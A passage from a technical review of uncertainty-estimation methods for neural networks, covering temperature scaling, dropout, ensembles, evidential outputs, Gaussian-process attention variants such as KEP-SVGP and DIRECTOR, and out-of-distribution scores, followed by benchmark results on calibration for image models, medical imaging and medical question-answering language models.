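Chow's rule and conformal prediction both start from scores that a model has already produced. Roughly seven kinds of method produce better scores. Some correct the model's output probabilities, some compare several predictions for the same case, and some redesign the attention layers to produce a variance along with each value. Most of these methods work with any neural network, not just transformers.

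### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the one-number correction mentioned earlier, divides every class score by a temperature T before the softmax step:

p(class k) = exp(score k / T) / Σ exp(score j / T), summed over all classes j

The developer trains the model as usual and then picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled cases kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 from the chest X-ray example give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0% instead of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The answer is still "normal", but a clinic that defers every case below 80% would now defer this one. The clinic therefore has to choose its threshold after scaling.

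Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of cases by confidence when there are two classes, but it can change the ranking when there are three or more. Suppose one scan has scores of 10, 8 and 0, and another has 10, 7 and 7. The model's confidence is 88% on the first and 91% on the second at T = 1, but 73% and 69% at T = 2. Results in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) fit this pattern. On film reviews with two possible labels, temperature scaling left the area under the risk curve (AURC) at 0.0353. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, it lowered the AURC slightly, from 0.0426 to 0.0405, and the ECE from 0.129 to 0.095.

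Temperature scaling adds almost no run time. It doesn't distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It also applies the same temperature T to clean and blurred scans, so a T that suits the original data may be wrong after a distribution shift.

### Monte Carlo dropout and UAT-LITE

Many developers train networks with dropout, which sets a random share of the internal values to zero at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally switch it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same case through the network M times and averages the results:

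p(class k) = (1/M) × Σ p(class k in run m), summed over the M runs

Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed this use of dropout in 2016, interpret the runs as samples from a range of plausible networks, so researchers treat the variation between runs as epistemic uncertainty. *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes dropout as the most common approach in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a scan. Its main drawback is that it needs many runs. Test-time augmentation is similar but varies the image instead of the network.

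The variation between runs also depends on how many values dropout removes, which the developer chooses. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested BERT, a widely used text transformer, on three language tasks. BERT's average ECE was 0.107 without dropout. Removing 10% of the values everywhere lowered it to 0.101, but removing between 10% and 30%, depending on the part of the network, raised it to 0.116.

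Their own method, UAT-LITE, uses the variation between runs inside the network as well as at the end. It measures how much each token, a word or part of a word, varies between runs at the network's input stage. It then adjusts the attention scores, which are the raw values that the network converts into attention weights:

new attention score = attention score × exp(−λ × U)

U is the standard deviation of each number in the token's list over the runs so far, averaged across the list, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the default version, U belongs to the token the layer is updating, so all of that token's attention scores shrink by the same factor. This evens out its attention weights, as a higher temperature would. If the factor is one half, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the weights change from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%.

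The network calculates U before its layers combine any words, so U can't reflect an ambiguity that arises only from a word's context. Hossain and colleagues leave measurement at later layers to future work, partly because it would need more runs.

UAT-LITE lowered the average ECE from 0.107 to 0.096. Hossain and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20%, but these figures give about 10%, and the ECE rose on one of the three tasks. Standard Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs reached 0.089. Temperature scaling alone reached 0.037, and combining it with UAT-LITE gave no improvement, at 0.038. With ten runs, UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a single ordinary run. If UAT-LITE has an advantage, it is in accuracy, which improved on a test designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues.

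Hossain and colleagues also ran tests on medical exam questions, where UAT-LITE with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.007. But it answered 25% of them correctly, which is close to guessing, so the low ECE means only that its confidence was low too.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that a developer trains separately on the same data, each from different random starting values. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. The entropy formula from the first section then splits its uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement. Suppose three networks estimate the chance of a tumour on two scans:

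| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 90% | 65% |
| Network 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Network 3 | 10% | 55% |
| Average prediction | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Average entropy of the three predictions | 0.553 | 0.966 |
| Disagreement | 0.418 | 0.005 |

For a tumour probability of p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at 1 when p = 50%. The ensemble is 60% confident on both scans. On scan A, disagreement between the networks makes up 43% of the uncertainty, which suggests that they lack knowledge. On scan B, the networks' predictions agree, and the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the image. Few real cases are likely to contrast this sharply, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that disagreement and ambiguity usually rise and fall together.

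Ensembles often improve accuracy as well. Compared with a single network, the five-network ensemble of Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 86.4% and lowered AURC from 0.043 to 0.028 and ECE from 0.129 to 0.100. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, also made an ensemble of seven-layer vision transformers for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was similar, at 87.2%, but its ECE was only 0.027. Such a large difference between similar experiments is a reason not to compare ECE across papers.

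An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, storage and computation of a single one. A car has to run all five on every camera frame.

### Evidential outputs

An evidential network produces estimates of both kinds of uncertainty in one run. Instead of a single probability for each class, it outputs an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. The amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are. Its parameters are α(k) = evidence for class k + 1. If there are K classes and S is the sum of the parameters, then

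average probability of class k = α(k) / S

uncertainty = K / S

With three classes and no evidence, each class has an average probability of one third, and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 9 for each class, the probabilities stay the same, but the uncertainty falls to 0.1. The difference is like that between a coin of unknown bias and a coin known to be fair.

Zou and colleagues list several medical uses, including a system for tissue slides that runs a vision transformer at several magnifications and combines the results according to the evidence from each. In their overview of segmentation, they say that single-run methods, including evidential ones, are somewhat less accurate but better at detecting unfamiliar images.

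Critics argue that the amount of evidence a network outputs does not measure knowledge, because the training data do not determine that amount. Each training scan usually has one label, with no record of how often similar scans turned out each way. Suppose half of all scans of a certain kind show a disease. A common loss is the average of −log p over the Dirichlet distribution, where p is the probability of the true class. This loss is 1.00 if the network outputs no evidence for either class. It falls to 0.72 with evidence of 9 for each class and to 0.70 with evidence of 99 for each, although the average prediction is 50% in all three cases.

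More evidence therefore always lowers the loss in this example, whether the training set contains ten such scans or ten thousand. Developers add a penalty to stop the evidence from growing without limit, and the strength of that penalty largely determines the final amount of evidence. Another common loss depends only on the average prediction, so it would be the same for all three amounts.

An evidential score can still help flag unusual images if the network happens to output less evidence for them. But a developer can't assume that high uncertainty on a rare class means the class had too few training examples.

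### Attention as a Gaussian process

The next approach gets a variance from the attention calculation itself. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each part of the input, such as one square of an X-ray: a query, a key and a value. It compares the square's query with every square's key and gives more weight to the values of those that match best:

output for square i = Σ weight(query i, key j) × value j, summed over all squares j

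Statisticians use a calculation similar to attention to predict an unknown quantity as a weighted sum of known ones, giving larger weights to more similar cases. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel. A Gaussian process also uses a kernel, and it gives each prediction a variance.

Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, spell out the correspondence. The keys are inputs with known outcomes, the values are noisy measurements of those outcomes, and the queries are new inputs. The standard Gaussian process formulas are then

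mean = K(Q,K) × [K(K,K) + σ²I]⁻¹ × V

variance = K(Q,Q) − K(Q,K) × [K(K,K) + σ²I]⁻¹ × K(K,Q)

K(Q,K) is the matrix of similarities between queries and keys, and the other K terms are defined the same way. V contains the values, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The mean replaces the ordinary attention output.

The variance is highest with no keys and falls as more keys resemble the query. In an example with one key, the noise variance is 0.1 and the kernel gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself. A query with a similarity of 0.9 to the key then has a variance of 1 − 0.9²/1.1 = 0.26, while a query with a similarity of 0.1 has a variance of 0.99.

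The "known" inputs in this calculation are other squares of the same image, not scans of other patients. A square that looks unlike the rest of its image gets a higher variance even if the training data contained thousands of similar squares. The training data affect the variance only through what the network has learned, so this variance measures epistemic uncertainty less directly than the variance of an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to data from different patients.

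Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), from 2023, applied this idea to transformers, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that, in its standard form, computing time grows with the cube of the number of image patches or words, so an input twice as long takes about eight times as long to process. A faster variant's computing time still grows with the square of that number.

The second drawback is that a Gaussian process needs a symmetric kernel, meaning that A must be as similar to B as B is to A. Ordinary attention can be asymmetric. For example, "it" can attend strongly to "tumour" while "tumour" attends only weakly to "it". SGPA forces symmetry by computing queries and keys in the same way, which limits the relationships that the layer can represent.

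Chen and colleagues designed KEP-SVGP to remove this restriction. The table of attention weights, A, is asymmetric, but its products with Aᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped, are symmetric. AAᵀ compares squares by the attention weights they give, and AᵀA compares them by the weights they receive. KEP-SVGP uses each product as the kernel of a separate Gaussian process and combines the two outputs.

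KEP-SVGP also keeps only the strongest patterns in A, so a few divisions replace the slow matrix inversion. On the film reviews, one pass through the training data took 17 seconds with ordinary attention, 32 with KEP-SVGP and 1,662 with SGPA. Mahfoozi and colleagues instead reduce computation by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of random wave functions. With 64 of these and 1,000 words, the main calculation takes on the order of 4 million steps instead of a billion. They report better calibration at similar accuracy on image and text benchmarks.

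KEP-SVGP improved accuracy and ranking more than calibration. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.7% and lowered the AURC from 0.043 to 0.035, the best result of any single model Chen and colleagues tested. Its ECE was 0.106, slightly worse than temperature scaling at 0.095. A last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, had an ECE of 0.015. But on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the Laplace method raised the ECE from 0.310 to 0.380.

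Chen and colleagues also tested whether the second Gaussian process was useful. In a two-layer network that judges whether sentences are grammatical, the ECE was 0.161 with both processes, compared with 0.190 or 0.218 when one process was used twice, depending on which one.

### How DIRECTOR connects the layers

By default, KEP-SVGP replaces only the last attention layer. Dao and colleagues also tried it in all seven layers of a vision transformer. ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.125 with the ordinary network to 0.070, but accuracy also fell, from 83.8% to 82.7%.

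They blame the way uncertainty passes between layers. After each attention layer, a transformer applies a normalization step and a feed-forward network, which processes each square separately. Both take and return plain lists of numbers, without variances. If an attention layer draws a random sample from its distribution, the result is still random after these steps but no longer Gaussian with a known mean and variance. Each Gaussian process also describes uncertainty separately, without accounting for how the layers learned to work together. Dao and colleagues found that when every layer used KEP-SVGP, the correlation between early and later features fell quickly with depth.

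Their method, DIRECTOR, starts from a trained network and works as follows:

1. Regroup the network's operations so that each block ends with an attention layer. The calculations stay the same, but the feed-forward network now comes before the attention layer and helps determine the block's mean and variance. The network becomes a chain of Gaussian steps.
2. Run the training images through the network without changing it, and record the mean and variance at each step.
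3. Train one small network to reproduce all of these steps and also to give the right final answer.
4. For a new image, apply the small network once for each original block, drawing a random sample every time, and classify the result.

The idea comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures through a similar chain of random steps. Because the same small network performs every step, it can learn how one step relates to the next.

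Dao and colleagues compared DIRECTOR with other methods on the two CIFAR collections and on CoLA, a set of sentences that a model must judge as grammatical or not. The CoLA score is the correlation between the model's judgments and the correct labels, multiplied by 100, and a model that guesses scores about 0.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CoLA score | CoLA ECE |
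|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8% | 0.125 | 52.9% | 0.307 | 29.9 | 0.264 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.8% | 0.092 | 52.9% | 0.171 | 29.9 | 0.232 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.1% | 0.095 | 53.5% | 0.259 | 30.0 | 0.250 |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 0.019 | 52.8% | 0.103 | 31.5 | 0.262 |
| KEP-SVGP, last layer | 84.5% | 0.109 | 55.7% | 0.271 | 30.9 | 0.250 |
| KEP-SVGP, all layers | 82.7% | 0.070 | 57.1% | 0.213 | 29.3 | 0.190 |
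| DIRECTOR | 84.7% | 0.052 | 60.9% | 0.214 | 32.1 | 0.129 |

DIRECTOR had the best accuracy or score on all three datasets, but not always the best calibration. SGPA had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10, though its accuracy was 9 points lower, and both SGPA and temperature scaling were better calibrated on CIFAR-100. The CoLA figures varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.057 on DIRECTOR's ECE, but Dao and colleagues report that most of the improvements were statistically significant after 40 runs.

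DIRECTOR is also fairly fast. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary transformer, 2.1 for KEP-SVGP in all layers and 4.5 for SGPA. Still, the ensemble of ordinary transformers was more accurate and better calibrated than a single DIRECTOR model, with 87.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.027. A developer who can run several networks may not need a new kind of attention layer, although an ensemble of DIRECTOR models did better still, with 89.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016.

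Most tests of these attention-specific methods used small models. The vision transformer in the table has about 6 million parameters, the text transformer has about 3 million, and the CIFAR photographs are 32 pixels wide. Dao and colleagues ran two larger tests. In one, they rebuilt only the last three blocks of a language model with 494 million parameters, and the ECE fell slightly, from 0.059 to 0.055.

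In the other test, which used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, the ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.016 while accuracy dropped from 97.9% to 97.2%. A model that is right 97.9% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2.1 points on average, so the original network must have been badly underconfident. A temperature below 1 might have corrected much of that with little extra computation, but the comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled version.

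### Distance and energy scores

Distance and energy scores measure how unfamiliar an input is. They need only one run and work with networks that are already trained.

The energy score uses information that softmax discards. Class scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The energy score keeps their overall size:

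energy = T × log Σ exp(score j / T), summed over all classes j

With T = 1, it is 4.17 for the first set and 14.17 for the second. Under this sign convention, an unusually low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Distance scores use the network's internal features, the lists of numbers just before the final output. A simple version measures how far a new image's features lie from the average for each class. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, use direction instead. They find the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary, then calculate

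geometry score = length of the part of (h − μ) along the main directions / length of (h − μ)

where h is the pixel's feature list and μ is the average for familiar pixels. If the only main direction is horizontal and h − μ is (3, 4), the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A score near 1 means that the pixel differs from the average in a familiar way. This misses strange objects whose features happen to lie along the main directions, so Zhang and colleagues also use energy. They convert both scores to a common scale and give geometry a weight of 0.6 and energy 0.4.

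Zhang and colleagues tested the combination of geometry and energy on road scenes that contained object types missing from the training labels. The AUC for telling unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones was 0.854, compared with 0.828 for geometry alone, 0.817 for energy alone and 0.812 for the entropy of an ensemble. But the ensemble did better when the detector had to catch nearly all the unfamiliar pixels, which arguably matters most for obstacles on the road. The test used a small subset of the data, chosen to limit the effects of extreme weather and lighting, so it is unclear how the combined score would perform in heavy fog.

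A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detecting unfamiliar images. The last-layer Laplace method had a low ECE of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, but when Chen and colleagues mixed in photographs of house numbers, it detected them with an AUC of only 0.76. Ordinary softmax confidence reached 0.87, despite its much worse calibration.

### Models that generate text

A model that writes radiology reports produces one token at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, and it gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of 36%. To avoid penalizing long answers, developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This takes almost no extra computation but requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

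Token probabilities also measure uncertainty about wording. "No pneumonia" and "the lungs are clear of pneumonia" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. A low probability may therefore mean only that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is, which uses a few extra tokens and requires no access to the model's internals. But the model generates a stated "90%" as it does any other text, and may do so whether or not such answers are usually right. A hospital would have to check stated confidence against real outcomes, as it would any other score.

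Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a second model groups answers that imply each other. The entropy across these groups is the uncertainty score. For example, a model asked about a scan ten times might answer "pneumonia" four times, "the patient has pneumonia" three times and "a tumour" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping the two pneumonia wordings gives 0.88 bits, because seven of the ten answers then count as the same answer.

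Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. It also can't show whether answers vary because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has several good answers. And it takes a lot of computation, since it requires generating ten full answers and comparing them.

### Costs and requirements

The run times for UAT-LITE and the Gaussian process methods come from the tests above and would differ on other hardware.

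| Method | Extra computation per case | What the developer needs | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Almost none | Class scores and labelled cases kept out of training | Total uncertainty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One full run per sample | A network with dropout | Epistemic uncertainty |
| UAT-LITE | About 23 times the normal time with ten runs | Dropout and access to the attention layers | Epistemic uncertainty |
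| Deep ensemble | One full run per network | Several separately trained networks | Both kinds, imperfectly separated |
| Evidential outputs | Almost none | A new output layer and loss, and training with them | Both kinds in principle, but the epistemic part depends on the penalty |
| SGPA | About 3.4 times the normal time | Training with new attention layers | Variance of the attention outputs |
| KEP-SVGP | About 1.1 to 1.6 times the normal time | Training with new attention layers | Variance of the attention outputs |
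| DIRECTOR | About 1.3 times the normal time | A trained network and further training of a small one | Variance carried through the layers |
| Energy and distance scores | Almost none | Class scores or internal features, and familiar examples | Unfamiliarity of the input |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | Uncertainty about wording and content |
| Stated confidence | A few extra tokens | A suitable prompt | No defined quantity |
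| Semantic entropy | Several full answers and comparisons | Repeated sampling and a model that compares meanings | Disagreement in meaning |

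## Benchmark measurements of calibration

How much these methods can help depends on how well calibrated a model already is. Researchers have measured calibration on public datasets for years, and the results have changed as the models have changed.

### Overconfident networks and the first vision transformers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two generations of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to find local patterns such as edges. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 0.165 compared with LeNet's 0.049. Making a network deeper or wider raised its ECE. Late in the training of one ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by NLL.

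Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 0.013. It also did better than corrections with many more parameters on most of the image datasets, which suggests that the main fault was general overconfidence. But the method assumes that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same source as the test images.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained convolutional networks and chose the temperature on clean photographs, then tested the networks on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table gives the median ECE across the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

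| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than on clean images, and the ensemble performed best under strong distortion. On data about online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse when the researchers scrambled some features, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. None of the methods handled unknown classes well. In a test on bacterial DNA that included types missing from the training data, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

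Two years later, the trend towards overconfidence seemed to have ended. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) evaluated 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, and their calibration worsened more slowly as images became more corrupted. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. One convolutional network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture was responsible for the newer models' better calibration.

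They also found that, within one family of networks, the more accurate models had a lower ECE with some numbers of bins and a higher ECE with others. This happens because small bins produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 90% confidence. In a bin of ten answers it won't always get exactly nine right, and the average gap is 7 percentage points. For a perfectly calibrated model at 60%, the average gap is 12 points. With 1,000 answers per bin, the gaps shrink to 0.8 and 1.2 points. Small bins therefore inflate ECE more for less accurate models. The comparison between families did not depend on the number of bins, since the Brier score and NLL gave similar results.

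A small difference in ECE may not matter much for a system that abstains on doubtful cases. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower expected cost at every abstention rate up to 70%.

### Underconfidence in newer image models

By 2025, some of the most accurate image models were underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer). ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, and the other four are transformers.

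On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but had larger calibration errors because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

Hekler and colleagues list the architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as possible causes of the underconfidence, but did not test them. Label smoothing, one such technique, could cause underconfidence because it lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% to, say, 90%. A network that learned this target perfectly would be 90% confident even if it were always right.

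Temperature scaling easily corrects underconfidence on familiar images. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, slightly below the Vision Transformer's 0.021 after the same correction.

The researchers then used 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. They included 95 made with software that applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The other two contain real photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that follows the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, whose creators picked images that a ResNet gets wrong. The older networks became less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger, but the newer ones generally improved. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

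Part of this improvement occurs because the newer networks start out underconfident. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clean images, but 70% for both on corrupted ones. Its calibration error disappears, even though its accuracy fell by 16 points and its confidence by only 7. But the newer networks also moved less far towards overconfidence than the older ones did, so their starting point doesn't explain all of the improvement.

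Temperature scaling removes this safety margin. If it raises the confidence in the example to 86% on clean images and 80% on corrupted ones, confidence matches accuracy on the clean images but differs from it by 10 points on the corrupted ones. EVA showed this pattern at the two highest levels of corruption, where temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Recalibration also worsened EVA's calibration on the milder ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. A developer who expects unfamiliar images should therefore also test the uncorrected model.

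### Why medical images gave a different result

Hekler and colleagues repeated the comparison on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. They used ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted each one in two stages:

1. Replace the final layer with a new one for the medical classes, and train only that layer.
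2. Train the whole network, with smaller adjustments to the early layers so that they keep the basic visual features they have already learned.

They chose the training settings for accuracy, by cross-validation on the training images, and used the separate validation images only for recalibration.

On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Hekler and colleagues plot the calibration errors without stating the ECE values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The breast result is also uncertain because that dataset is small. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins, so even a test on all 780 images would put an average of only 52 in each. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

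Recalibration worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three datasets. The more flexible corrections, which had done best on ImageNet, were less reliable than temperature scaling. One reason may be a shortage of labelled images, which Hekler, Brinker and Buettner had warned about in an earlier paper.

The newer networks also lost their unusual behaviour under shift. When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs, including black corners and stray lettering like those in real clinical images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every network. They conclude that the newer networks were robust on ImageNet because they had been pretrained on huge numbers of similar images. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy, while BEiT deteriorated least.

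They attribute the advantage of convolutional networks to the nature of medical images. Diagnosis often depends on subtle local patterns at several scales, which convolutional filters are designed to detect, whereas a transformer first divides the image into squares. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from other causes. It included only two networks of each kind, which differed in pretraining as well as architecture, and the better calibration may partly result from higher accuracy. Transformers might also need more medical images to learn local patterns, although the convolutional networks did better even on the large retinal dataset. Minderer and colleagues had used the same architectural difference to explain why transformers did better on ImageNet. The result gives hospitals good reason to test both kinds of network on their own images.

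### Recalibration with real changes of scanner and patients

Artificial corruption changes only the image, but at a new hospital the scanner, the patients and the disease rates may all differ at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical. The mammograms came from different scanners and the tissue slides had different stains. For the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the equipment, patients and disease rates all changed. They used the same strength of label smoothing and similar techniques on every dataset, because a developer can't tune a model for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

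For single models, the most consistent correction was temperature scaling with unrelated photographs of textures added to the recalibration images. Roschewitz and colleagues added a number of textures equal to about a tenth of those images. Corrections that included the textures gave the best calibration under shift on every dataset, and this simple version matched a more complex method designed for shifted data. However, calibration on familiar images got worse on several datasets. The textures probably make the model less confident overall, which improves calibration when accuracy falls but worsens it otherwise.

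Averaging an ensemble of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Under shift, it worked best when the researchers applied temperature scaling to each model before averaging. Adding the texture photographs often made ensembles worse.

Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A further test indicated that the pretraining, not model size, was responsible. This is another reason to doubt that convolution alone explains the medical results of Hekler and colleagues.

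### Stated and sampled confidence in medical answers

Calibration measurements are less common for models that generate text. According to the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare*, a minority of studies report calibration, and these often find that models are overconfident when they are wrong.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions and correlated each model's average confidence on correct answers with its accuracy. This correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a given model is less confident when it is wrong.

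Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models were from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with between 2 and 38 billion parameters. The questions asked, for example, which organ or abnormality a scan shows. To measure sampled confidence, the researchers generated 20 answers to each question and checked how often the answers agreed in meaning.

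All eight models were overconfident. InternVL3-8B had the smallest gap between average confidence and accuracy (81.1% and 61.8%), and Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest (94.3% and 60.5%). Moving to a larger model in the same family improved calibration in eight comparisons and worsened it in seven.

Byun and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. The table compares the two approaches for three mid-sized models. Closed questions, unlike open ones, have fixed choices such as yes or no. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin, because in the usual version most answers from very overconfident models fall into the top few bins.

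| Model and question type | Error, sampled | Error, stated | AUC, sampled | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, closed | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0.551 | 0.600 |
| InternVL3-8B, closed | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.663 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, closed | 0.165 | 0.371 | 0.598 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, open | 0.400 | 0.363 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| InternVL3-8B, open | 0.228 | 0.352 | 0.764 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, open | 0.256 | 0.539 | 0.706 | 0.603 |

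Sampled confidence was better calibrated than stated confidence for InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT, and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Stated confidence did better on both measures for Qwen3-VL. A likely reason is that Qwen3-VL gave nearly the same answer every time, so its samples varied too little to indicate how reliable an answer was. On closed questions, neither approach was much better than chance at picking out errors. Sampling adds few output tokens when answers are short, with ten samples for a closed question taking about 29 tokens, compared with 26 for one answer with a stated confidence.

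Rewording the request for a confidence figure helped little. The best variant, which asks for several candidate answers, still had an ECE of 0.356 on open questions. Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but has two fitted parameters, reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed ones. With equal-sized bins, however, the errors after this correction were more than twice as high, at 0.100 and 0.109. Byun and colleagues also fitted and tested the correction on questions from the same datasets, so the benefit might be smaller at a hospital with different images.

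Platt scaling does not change the ranking of answers. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a score that indicates whether an answer depends on the image. The score is based on ten answers about the original image and ten about a slightly altered copy. Adding it raised the AUC by an average of 5.3 percentage points. For InternVL3's stated confidence on open questions, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.742.

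In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their method reduced ECE by 40% on average. Byun and colleagues object that the study covered only closed questions, stated confidence and models of a single size. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) says that stated confidence is the most practical kind but is poorly calibrated without further training.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Separating Capability from Confidence* that training a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time can push the confidence towards 0% or 100%, so they train the two separately. They also test whether confidence falls when they swap the patient's image for another real one and the model's answer changes from right to wrong. If it doesn't fall, the confidence probably comes from the wording of the question or some other cue outside the image.

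Some commercial models are much better calibrated on general questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 with 77% accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 with 76%. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344 with 55% accuracy. A human tester had the lowest ECE. These results don't show how the same models would do on scans.

### Incomplete information and disputed answers

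Most medical benchmarks supply all the facts at once, but a doctor often has to start with a few symptoms. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) imitated the doctor's situation by revealing 583 cases in stages, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record. At each stage, a language model proposed a diagnosis, and the researchers computed its confidence with 27 methods.

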